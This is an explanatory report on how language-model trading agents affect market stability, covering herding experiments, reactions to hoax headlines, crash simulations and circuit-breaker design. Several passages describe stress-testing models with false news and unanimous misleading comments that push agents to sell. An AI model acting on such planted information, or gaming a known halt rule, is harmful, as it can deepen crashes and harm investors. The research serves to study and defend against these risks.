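In an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that was right 70% of the time. They could also see the earlier trades and the current price, which a computer updated after each trade. Before trading, they stated what they would do for each signal. A trader who would buy in both cases was ignoring their own signal, and was copying the others if most earlier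 traders had bought.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment with four language models released in 2024 and early 2025. In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders always did best by following their own signals. In another, the price adjusted too slowly because the computer set it as if earlier traders probably had no information, so copying them could be profitable, as in Avery and Zemsky's model.

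| Share of decisions | People, full adjustment | AI, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | AI, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Copied earlier trades | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against earlier trades whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

In the remaining decisions, traders mostly chose not to trade on at least one of the signals. In a revised version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated how often people copied, because the original study did not report the figures in this form.

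The models mostly ignored what other traders had done, so they did not copy them. In one session with slow price adjustment, four purchases and one sale had raised the price to about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, which is correct only for someone who cannot see the earlier trades. Accounting for those trades gives values of 96 and 83, so it was better to buy with either signal.

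Agents may lose this independence if their owners tune them for profit. After Hansen and Lee told the models when copying would be profitable, the models copied in 47% of decisions in the slow market, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The revised version simulates longer markets in which traders behave like these coached models. The price usually ended very close to the true value, but in a few runs an early wrong signal started a cascade, and the price ended almost 100 away from that value.

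The experiment also tests only whether agents copy the market. Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring private information to follow the market, and they set aside the risk that many traders use the same model. In the slow market, three of the four models followed their own signal every time, so agents running on any of those three would have made the same trade if given the same signal. Hansen and Lee acknowledge in the revision that traders who use AI to interpret news might have more similar signals.

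Agents can make the same mistake without copying each other. When an experiment changed its colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought on bad news and sold on good. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If a fleet of agents had run on the older model, they would all have traded in the wrong direction.

### One model, different expectations

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found that agents with the same model and prompt do not always act alike. They studied a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to take out $1 now or stay. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets for every $1 it pays out, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

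How much an investor earns by staying depends on the strength of the fund's investments, θ, and on how many others leave. If θ is 0.6, staying pays $1.20 when everyone else stays but only $0.79 when the other 29 leave. An investor should always leave if θ is below 0.5 and always stay if it is above 0.77. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do.

Anand and colleagues filled the fund with two kinds of AI investor. Some were Q-learning programs, which started with no knowledge of the game and used trial and error across 500,000 rounds to learn which action paid more. The others ran on DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons through a problem before answering. Each DeepSeek-R1 investor received the same prompt in a separate request, with the model's randomness set to zero.

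The Q-learning programs and the language-model investors both behaved as theory predicts when one choice was clearly better. In the middle range of θ, the Q-learning programs all left below a certain value and all stayed above it. The language-model investors split, because some expected the others to leave and some expected them to stay. They coordinated better when each received a slightly different estimate of θ instead of the exact figure, because the private estimates led them to similar expectations about what the others would do. Agents that share a model may therefore act in unison when the signal is clear but split when each has to guess what the others will do.

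In one variation, the fund either paid a high return or defaulted and paid nothing, with the same average return as before. The language-model investors behaved much as they had without the risk, but the Q-learning programs left too often, even when θ was high. After a default, a program tries staying less often, so it has fewer chances to learn that staying usually pays. Because a default affects every investor who stayed, many programs make this mistake at the same time.

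### Whether different models err together

If a fleet of agents runs on several models, the models' mistakes might cancel out. Ross and colleagues tested this by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and removed the part of its orders that the gap between price and value explained. They then measured how closely the remaining parts moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

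The correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and also with ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Together, a pair's average score and whether both models came from the same company explained 58% of the variation in correlation when the scores came from the test, and 48% when they came from the ratings. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

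This evidence is suggestive, but seven models are a small sample. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect much of the result. At most three of the 21 pairs came from the same company, too few to rule out a company effect. Weak models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if their assessments of the market did not differ systematically.

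Some of the correlation between the models' orders comes from sensible reactions to trends and analysts' views. Two capable models may agree because both understood an analyst's report correctly. To learn whether agreement does harm, researchers also need to test the models with false information.

### Headlines and hoaxes

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave false, unsourced news to three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil, and had to buy, sell or hold after seeing recent prices and its profit or loss. In half the cases, it also saw a report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

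DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. They had no information about other agents, so they were reacting to the same report rather than copying each other.

Without a headline, the models differed widely from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its shares were already worth less than it had paid. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

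Wang and Saxena also replayed four real hoaxes: the fake Emulex press release, the tweet from the hacked Associated Press account, a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly.

| Hoax | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold | Luna sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet | 99% | 96% | Under 4% |
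| Pentagon explosion | 99% | 90% | Under 4% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of them it wrote that the news needed confirmation. It applied this caution inconsistently, selling every time on the press release and usually on the unsourced report of an investigation. Luna may have sold on the press release because it looks official and concerns the company itself, but that would not explain why it sold on the unsourced report.

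Testing a model on famous hoaxes can also make it look more sceptical than it is. The figures for the Associated Press tweet come from a version that replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. It apparently recognised the event from its training data, which would not help with a new hoax.

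The models had no way to look for a second source, so holding was their most cautious response. An agent with a search tool might do better, but it might also find several outlets repeating the same mistake, as they did with the tariff headline in 2025.

### Better prices until the shared information is wrong

To find out how such reactions affect a price, Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one asset and 100 rounds of trading. The asset's true value starts at $100, rises to $120 after a third of the rounds and falls to $90 after two-thirds. In each round, language-model agents receive the current price, recent prices, their cash and asset balances, and a rough estimate of the true value. Other traders buy and sell at random. The price then moves in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales, averaged over all traders.

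Replacing more of the random traders with agents steadily shrank the average gap between price and true value for all three models tested. When agents made up the whole market, the gap was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected the price more slowly.

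Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments about the market in each round. Mixed and vague comments did little harm. In a harsher test, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. An agent that accepted this would value a $120 asset at $92–96, so it would sell at $100 when it should buy.

With these false comments, the pricing error in a market of only AI agents was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. When the comments were mixed, every order had pushed the price towards the true value. When they were false, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of those from Sonnet, the most capable model.

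This test is much harsher than most real hoaxes because the false comments were unanimous, lasted for all 100 rounds and included trading instructions. The market had no informed people who could profit by betting against the misled agents. The market price depends on the average order, so doubling the number of agents would not double their effect. The simulation can show what happens as agents replace other traders, but not how many agents it takes to cause a crash.

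### How a few hundred agents cause a crash

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, every extra agent adds to the selling. The market runs for one hour in one-second steps, and the asset is always worth $100. Some traders know this value and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below it. Each share that sellers offer beyond this demand lowers the price by at least $0.0004, and by up to five times as much when prices have been volatile.

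Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides every four minutes, the time a published trading agent needed to reason about a trade. The agents' decisions are spread over those four minutes. They buy, sell or hold as often as the real models did in the earlier tests, and any agent that sells puts all its shares in one order.

After a false headline about an investigation, 100 agents following DeepSeek's answers caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. Falls this large occurred in 30% of runs with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. Results for the other two models were similar.

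The change is so abrupt because the agents sell faster than the other traders buy. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares within four minutes, they sell 500 shares a second. The informed traders buy at that rate only when the price is about $6 too low. Orders also bunch together by chance, and each order moves the price more once the price has become volatile, so the deepest fall averaged close to 10%. A seller unconnected with the agents could sell the same 120,000 shares over ten minutes and lower the price by only 2.6%.

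Wang and Saxena also tested how the agents respond when somebody else starts the fall. The table shows the average deepest fall with no agents and with 400 agents of each kind.

| Agents | False headline | Outside sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | Outside sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
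| DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Luna agents sold in response to the headline and ignored falling prices, so they could start a crash but did not deepen one. Their part in the headline crash came from many of them selling at about the same time, without a feedback loop. DeepSeek agents also responded to the price, so their sales led to more sales. They almost doubled the fall caused by the larger outside sale, which would take a loop gain of about 0.47 in the simple formula. With 800 DeepSeek agents, the fall reached 23.7%.

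These estimates rest on only nine answers from the model for each market situation. To see how much the small sample mattered, Wang and Saxena repeatedly redrew the answers at random. The deepest fall from the larger sale with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. Results for the smaller sale were far less stable, and 300 DeepSeek agents turned it into a crash in 40% to 100% of runs. The result for the false headline is firmer, because DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every answer.

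Recorded answers could also miss how a model reacts to prices that its own agents have moved. In a further check, Luna made each agent's decision afresh during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, as it had with the recorded answers.

True news can cause a similar problem. When the asset's value really fell by 8% in Wang and Saxena's market, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value. These agents had only a headline and recent prices. Ross and colleagues found that agents with sound information improve prices, but their agents had an estimate of the asset's value and could stop selling when the price reached it. Real agents may know that news is bad without knowing how far the price should fall, so Wang and Saxena's market is probably the better guide to how they would react to a sudden headline.

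### How large a fleet would have to be

The threshold of 100 to 300 agents depends on how much trading the market can absorb. With twice as much buying from informed traders, 200 DeepSeek agents never caused a crash after the headline, though 400 always did. Halving the share of agents that received the headline had the same effect. The number of agents needed to cause a crash rose roughly in proportion to market depth, in markets up to ten times as deep.

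Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times as deep as their main one, would be about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each simulated agent has $30,000 in a single stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood holds roughly $1,700 in total. The 1,500 agents would have $45 million, or about 18% of the money Robinhood reported in agentic accounts. That large a share is unlikely to be in one thinly traded stock, although that could change if customers gave agents more money or many agents bought the same popular stock.

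The other traders in the simulation always know the asset's true value, never run out of money and buy more as the price falls. In the 2010 crash, many firms withdrew when prices fell sharply, and fewer agents would be enough to cause a crash in a simulation that included this. But the simulated agents also sell everything at once and share a four-minute decision cycle, and crashes became less common when Wang and Saxena relaxed either assumption. The exact threshold is therefore a poor estimate for real markets.

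### Slower selling by agents that advise investors

Kohli studied agents that manage clients' savings over years instead of trading on a headline within minutes. The simulated market draws its returns from random stretches of the real price history of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. The agents are sets of rules, not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on measurements of real language models.

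Every agent checks its client's risk once a day. Half of the agents reduce their clients' shareholdings when recent volatility exceeds a target, and would halve them if volatility reached twice that target. Three in ten agents halve a client's shareholdings after the portfolio has lost 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves. The agents calculate volatility from the same prices in the same way, so it is a shared signal even for agents that disagree about which shares to buy.

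Kohli measured the fall that the agents' own trading caused over five-day periods. In the worst 1% of periods, the fall exceeded 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market's value, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The loss grew more slowly than the money they managed, partly because the simulation applies a square-root law to large orders.

To separate the effect of automation from that of similar views, Kohli gave the same views to a slower adviser that reviewed each client once a month, on staggered days. The AI agents caused falls 1.5–1.9 times as large as the slower adviser did. The evidence for a difference of this size is weak, because the estimate at 5% adoption was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79.

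The agents did the most harm when prices fell quickly. Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, and the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the lowest point, and the market fell 1.5 percentage points less than it did without them.

Sharing an AI provider did not add to these market-wide losses. Among agents with strong views, losses were somewhat larger when every agent's views were independent. If all agents like the same shares, their purchases absorb some of the selling that the risk rules require. This benefit largely disappeared when Kohli made price moves proportional to the amount sold, so it depends on how the simulation treats large orders.

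### When a mix of models helps

In the three simulations, whether diversity among models makes a market safer depends on which agents receive the signal and whether the models respond to it differently. This is why their results appear to conflict. Ross and colleagues argue that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated mistakes. Kohli finds that it does not reduce market-wide selling but does limit the damage when one provider fails. In Wang and Saxena's market, 400 agents divided among the three models deepened the large outside crash to 12.8%, while DeepSeek alone deepened it to 17.3%.

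In one test, Kohli made some agents too pessimistic for five days. When the error affected only one provider, how far the market fell depended on how many agents used that provider. The number of providers hardly mattered when all of them received the same false information.

| Source of the error | Agents affected | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant consumer chatbot provider | 80% | 1.05% |
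| The largest provider to businesses | 40% | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |
| All providers, with today's consumer market shares | 100% | 1.22% |
| All of ten equal providers | 100% | 1.28% |

The mathematics behind this extends the formula for the correlation floor. Ross and colleagues divide the variance in agents' reactions into a part shared by agents that use the same family of models, a part shared by all agents, and a part specific to each agent. Mixing many families averages out only the first part.

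Suppose 30% of the variance is common to all agents, 40% is shared only within a family, and 30% is specific to each agent. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.7, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.3. The average of a very large fleet from one family varies as much as the average of 1.4 independent agents, compared with 3.3 for a fleet spread over many families. If a false headline makes the variance common to all agents ten times as large, these figures fall to 1.1 and 1.2. Using many families therefore more than doubles the effective number of independent agents in ordinary conditions, but makes almost no difference after such a headline.

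This calculation assumes that all the models react to the headline in the same way, but Luna's response to the Associated Press tweet shows that they may not. If a third of the agents in a fleet used Luna and held their shares, the fleet would need about 50% more agents to cause a crash. Every model sold on the Emulex press release, so mixing models would not have raised that number in the Emulex case.

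The same reasoning applies to falling prices. Wang and Saxena's mixed fleet did less damage because Luna did not sell when prices fell and Gemini sold less often than DeepSeek. Adding another company's model that sold as readily as DeepSeek would have done little to reduce the damage. The number of providers is therefore a poor measure of diversity, and regulators would learn more by testing each model in the same falling market and comparing how much each one sells.

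Owners can also make agents differ by giving them different instructions. Wang and Saxena told each agent to act as one of five kinds of investor, including a long-term saver and a momentum trader, who follows recent price trends. After the false headline, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4% of runs, compared with about 92% when all had the same prompt. With 400 agents, the market still crashed in every run. The instructions also gave Luna a new weakness. Its momentum traders sold as prices fell, and 400 Luna agents now deepened the large outside crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

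## Circuit breakers: when stopping everyone helps and when it hurts

Giving agents different models or instructions helps little once a signal is alarming enough to make all of them sell. A circuit breaker works even if the agents are identical, because it stops or limits trading once the price has moved a set amount, whatever they were reacting to. But most circuit breakers stop buyers as well as sellers, and traders who see a halt coming may hurry to sell before it starts.

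### The rules in force

The United States has one rule for the whole stock market and another for individual stocks. The market-wide rule depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close. According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a US government guide for investors, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closes at 5,000, the next day's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

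The 2010 crash did not trigger a market-wide halt. The first threshold at the time was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, according to the SEC, and the Dow never fell by more than about 9% on 6 May 2010. The S&P 500 was at one point about 8.6% below its previous close. Today's rule would therefore have stopped trading in every share, probably within a minute or two of when the futures began to recover.

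Limit up-limit down (LULD) has covered single stocks since 2013, when it replaced the simpler pauses introduced after the 2010 crash, according to an NYSE fact sheet. Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40.00 over the past five minutes. The band for large companies is 5% on either side, so no exchange may execute a trade below $38.00 or above $42.00. If heavy selling uses up every bid down to $38.00, the remaining sellers can only offer their shares at that price and wait. If buyers don't take all of those shares within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

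Most smaller companies have a 10% band, and shares priced at $3 or less have wider ones. LULD would have prevented the strangest trades of 2010. Procter & Gamble traded at about $60 shortly before the crash, so its shares could not have dropped straight to $39.37. The one-cent stub quotes would have been far outside any band.

The band follows the price, however, so a slower fall can stay within it. Suppose a $100 share loses $1 every minute. After 15 minutes it has fallen 15% to $85, but its average price over the last five minutes is $87.50, so the lower edge of the band is $83.13, still below the price.

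A paused stock restarts with an auction. Traders can send and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange publishes the price the auction would set if it ended then. Suppose sellers want to sell 5,000 shares at any price. Buyers want 2,000 at up to $39.50, another 2,000 at up to $39.20 and another 3,000 at up to $39.00. Only 4,000 shares would sell at $39.20, so the exchange sets the price at $39.00 and all 5,000 sell. In continuous trading, anyone who sold before these buyers arrived would have had to accept the bids already there.

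European exchanges choose their own thresholds. EU law requires them to be able to halt or constrain trading after a large price move in a short time. In draft rules from April 2025, ESMA proposed that they normally use two triggers. A dynamic trigger measures the move from a recent price, such as the last trade, and a static trigger measures it from a price that stays fixed for longer, such as the last auction.

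Suppose an exchange allows a stock to trade within 10% of its last auction price, €50, and within 3% of its last trade, €47. A sale at €45.50 would set off the dynamic trigger, whose limit is €45.59. If the price instead slid a few cents at a time, it would never set off the dynamic trigger but would reach the static limit at €45. The exchange usually responds with a volatility interruption, switching the stock from continuous trading to an auction for a few minutes.

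Circuit-breaker thresholds can differ greatly between exchanges that trade the same instrument (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers*, 2023), so a share may stop trading on one exchange and continue on another.

### What traders do before and during a halt

Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, argued that trading halts can bring buyers back during a crash. When prices move faster than orders can arrive, someone who thinks a share is worth $100 and tries to buy it at $92 may end up paying $97. This uncertainty, which they call transactional risk, makes cautious buyers order less or wait, and prices then swing even more because fewer people are buying. During a halt, the exchange can reduce this risk by publishing how many shares are for sale and the likely price.

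By this argument, a halt can help even if sellers don't calm down. Their orders may still be there when trading resumes, so buyers must arrive in the meantime. The right length for a halt therefore depends on who those buyers are. Five seconds may be enough for another trading program, but a pension fund manager would need much longer.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, looked at what happens before a halt. A fund that must sell by the end of the day would normally spread its orders out. If the price nears the threshold for a halt, the fund may soon be unable to sell, so it sells sooner. Its sales push the price closer to the threshold and give other sellers the same reason to hurry. Suppose this "magnet effect" raises the loop gain from 0.6 to 0.9 near the threshold. A further fall of 1% would then grow to 10% instead of 2.5%, unless the halt came first.

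The magnet effect can arise even if nobody has a deadline. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models a market in which optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. Borrowing is fairly safe while the optimists can sell some shares whenever the price drops, but they cannot sell during a halt. An investor with $100 of their own money and $200 of shares would lose the whole $100 if the shares reopened at half the price. The optimists therefore sell some of their shares before the halt, to pessimists who will only pay a low price.

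Chen and colleagues find that a halt rule lowers share prices and makes them more volatile, although it narrows the range of prices within a day. The rule also makes a price that is already close to the halt threshold more likely to reach it.

Automated agents would cause a magnet effect only if they anticipated halts. A stop-loss order does not anticipate them, because it responds only to its own trigger price. An agent that runs on a language model might, since the thresholds are public and probably appear in its training data.

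### What happened after real halts

An exchange halts a stock only after a violent move, which makes the effect of the halt hard to measure. If researchers compare halted stocks with calm ones, halts look harmful because the halted stocks were already in trouble. If they compare each stock with itself just before the halt, halts look helpful because volatility usually declines from a peak anyway.

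The five-second pause in E-Mini futures on 6 May 2010 is the best-known success. The exchange's software pauses trading when stop orders that are about to execute would push the price beyond a set range. The price began to recover soon after the pause, even though the fund company still had more than half of its contracts to sell. In their joint report, the US regulators said selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, as Greenwald and Stein's argument predicts.

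However, this was a single event, and buyers might have returned at that price without a pause. The pause also did not protect the stock market, where some shares reached their lows about two minutes later. In the sterling crash of 2016, a pause in futures trading probably made things worse, because firms that relied on futures prices stopped bidding elsewhere.

A similar problem affected the US stock market on 24 August 2015, when there were 1,278 LULD pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares but hold a basket of investments. Market makers set their bids for these funds using the prices of the shares inside them. Many of those shares opened late or were paused, so the market makers could not tell what the funds were worth. Some funds fell by a third or more while the shares they held fell much less.

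Repeated pauses also do not limit the total fall. When a fund reopens at a lower price, LULD sets a new band around that price, so the fund can fall again, pause again and reopen even lower.

Market-wide halts in China and the United States had very different results. China introduced its rule on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The table shows every day on which either country's rule stopped trading in January 2016 or March 2020.

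| Date | First halt | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | Reached 7% in about six minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | Reached 7% in about two minutes |
| US, 9 March 2020 | 7% | Closed 7.6% down |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 7% | Closed 9.5% down |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 7% | Closed 12.0% down |
| US, 18 March 2020 | 7% | Closed 5.2% down |

China suspended its rule after four trading days. On 4 January, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5% and about six minutes to fall the next 2%, which fits the magnet effect. But investors had other reasons to sell. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and China's currency was weakening. Large falls also happened without a circuit breaker. After the suspension, the index fell by about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January.

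The design probably explains part of the difference. China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and the S&P 500 never reached the second in March 2020. China's first threshold was also low for a market where falls of 5% had been fairly common in 2015.

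In 2021, a working group of US exchanges and trading firms concluded that the trading halts on four days in March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges in the group run the halts, and the group could not observe what would have happened without them.

### Comparing halts with near misses

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, examined the single-stock pauses that US exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash. Using Nasdaq order records, they compared changes in trading around pauses with changes around similar large price moves that had no pause, which removes much of the bias. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped prices reflect information. But afterwards prices were more volatile, and the gap between bids and asks was wider, than they would have been without a pause. Traders also behaved differently when they expected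 a pause.

European evidence is similar on the cost of trading but differs on volatility. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) studied halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 instruments. They found that prices were less volatile after a halt and that the auction price gave traders useful new information. But the gap between bids and asks widened sharply immediately after the halt, according to The Trade's *ESMA study finds circuit breakers significantly widen bid-ask spreads*.

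The wider gap is the more convincing result, because it appears in both studies and one would expect the gap to narrow as a market calms down. The drop in volatility is harder to credit to the halts, since some of it would probably have happened without them.

Halts can also disrupt trading on exchanges they do not cover. Subrahmanyam's model predicts that traders will move to a second market if the main one is about to halt. But Guillaumie and colleagues found that once a halt had begun, trading in the same instrument fell drastically on other exchanges, even though those exchanges stayed open. The researchers called this a "hidden circuit breaker", according to Investment Executive. The traders there were probably relying on prices from the main exchange. A regulator that halts one important market may therefore stop trading on several others without intending to.

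*The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, by Brugler, Linton and colleagues, measures such effects on other stocks by comparing halts on the London Stock Exchange with near misses, in which a stock moved almost far enough to cause a halt. If the threshold is 5%, a 5.1% fall in one stock and a 4.9% fall in another should alarm traders about equally, but only the first causes a halt.

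In an earlier study of London trading halts in July and August 2011, Brugler and Linton (2014) compared reopening auctions of different lengths. Longer auctions made later trading worse in stocks that were falling, but made no clear difference in stocks that were rising. A halt in one stock also reduced the spread of disorderly trading to other stocks when the market was falling, but increased it when the market was rising. In a falling market, a halt can therefore be bad for trading in the halted stock and still protect the rest of the market.

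### Stopping the agents instead of the market

These studies cover markets in which a halt stops everyone, but a broker could instead stop only the AI agents. Wang and Saxena tested both approaches in their simulated market, where a few hundred agents can cause a crash after a false headline. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that trade as DeepSeek did.

| Rule | False headline | Outside sale of 220,000 shares |
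|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| LULD | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents stop after losing 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents freeze after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

LULD never paused trading in 300 runs with a false headline, across all three models and fleets of 200 and 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price. The price never stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. LULD also never paused trading in 1,500 runs with real hoaxes, such as the Associated Press tweet. In the outside crash, it paused trading about twice per run but only partly offset the agents' selling.

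The result depends on how closely the simulation matches the real rule. The simulated average moves continuously, whereas real exchanges keep each reference price for at least 30 seconds and ignore changes of less than 1%. Real bands would therefore lag further behind a falling price, and a pause would start more easily. But a stock as thinly traded as the simulated one might well have a 10% band, which would make a pause less likely.

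The finding also applies only to halts triggered by moving averages. A static trigger like those in Europe, set 5% below the opening price of $100, would have stopped trading at $95.

The most effective single rule was the freeze, which Wang and Saxena call the fast path. If the price falls unusually far within 60 seconds, a program outside the language model blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes. The program can act without waiting for an agent's decision, which may take four minutes. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none describes such a rule.

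Faster models would not have removed the need for the freeze. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%, because they sold again before the market had absorbed their previous sales. With the freeze and the loss limit in place, the fall was 9.2%, the same as without agents.

The freeze also has two advantages over LULD in this test. First, it acts after a much smaller fall. Its threshold is three standard deviations, measured in calm conditions, or at most about 23 cents on the $100 share, while the LULD band is more than 20 times as wide. Second, it stops only the agents, so traders who know the share is worth $100 can keep buying.

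A similar rule did harm in 2010, when many firms that had been supplying bids stopped trading after a large price move. So freezing agents should help if they are mostly selling and hurt if other traders depend on them to buy. In the simulation, nearly all the dependable buying comes from traders the freeze does not affect. If AI agents became important market makers, the same rule could make a crash worse.

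The simulated agents also do not know the rule exists, so the test leaves out any magnet effect. An agent that knew a 23-cent fall could stop it from trading for ten minutes would have reason to sell at the first sign of trouble.

### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

Brokers can also limit each agent's losses. In the simulation, an agent with $30,000 of shares had to stop trading after losing $900, or 3%, but kept its shares. This prevented the agents from deepening the outside crash. It worked less well after the false headline because many agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of runs still ended in a crash.

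A conventional stop-loss uses the same 3% threshold but sells the shares. When Wang and Saxena tried this, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. It fell so far because agents that bought at about the same price reach the threshold at about the same time. If 400 agents sell 120,000 shares at once, and each share lowers the price by at least $0.0004, a $100 share would lose at least $48 before anyone could respond. Adding the freeze did not solve the problem because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The outside crash turned into a collapse in all 150 runs.

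A stop-loss can still make sense for one investor. If a company is heading for bankruptcy, an investor whose shares are sold early does better than one whose agent stops trading. But the protection depends on other investors not using the same threshold. A broker with many similar customers may therefore have to choose between offering each of them a stop-loss and preventing them from all selling at once.

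Wang and Saxena also tested whether stopping agents would trap investors after true bad news. When the share's value fell by 8%, investors whose agents had no limits ended 4.2–5.9 percentage points behind those who held their shares, because the agents sold below the new value. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the value fell only once in this test. If it had kept falling, investors who could not sell would have kept losing money.

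### The cost of false alarms

A sensitive trigger also stops agents when nothing is wrong. The table shows how often trading froze during a calm hour with 400 agents, and how much of that hour they could not trade.

| Agents | Trigger | Halts per calm hour | Minutes frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 standard deviations | 0.6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 5 standard deviations | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 standard deviations | 2.4 | 24 |
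| Gemini | 5 standard deviations | 1.5 | 15 |

Gemini agents caused more false alarms because they often bought after small falls, and their own trades moved the price. Luna agents did not trade in a calm hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced protection only slightly. With the loss limit also in place, every crash stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the depth it reached without agents.

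Real markets would probably produce more false alarms. The random price changes in the simulation follow a bell curve, so a fall of at least three standard deviations should occur in about one minute out of 740. Moves that large are much more common in real markets, especially when companies publish results. A broker could estimate the number of false alarms by applying the trigger to past prices and counting how often it would have stopped agents on days without a crash.

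### Restarting gradually

Software engineers also use the term circuit breaker for a program that stops sending requests to a failing service. Nygard popularised the idea in *Release It!* (2007). Suppose a fleet of agents relies on a server. The breaker normally lets every request through. If the server slows down and too many requests fail, the breaker blocks all requests for a set time so that the server can recover. It then lets a few through as a test, and resumes normal traffic only if they succeed.

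An exchange can restart with an auction, which deals with a large backlog of orders at once by finding a price at which enough people will buy. A server can't use a price to clear its backlog, and the whole fleet could overload it again by returning at the same moment, so engineers let requests back in gradually or add jitter to the restart times.

Some systems avoid a complete stop. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google engineers describe a method in which each client, meaning a program that uses the server, blocks some of its own requests. It counts its requests over the past two minutes and how many the server accepted, then blocks each new request with probability

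max[0, (requests − K × accepted)/(requests + 1)]

K is usually 2, so the client blocks about 20% of new requests if the server accepted 400 of 1,000, and none if it accepted at least half. The client therefore reduces traffic in proportion to the problem and restores it as the server recovers.

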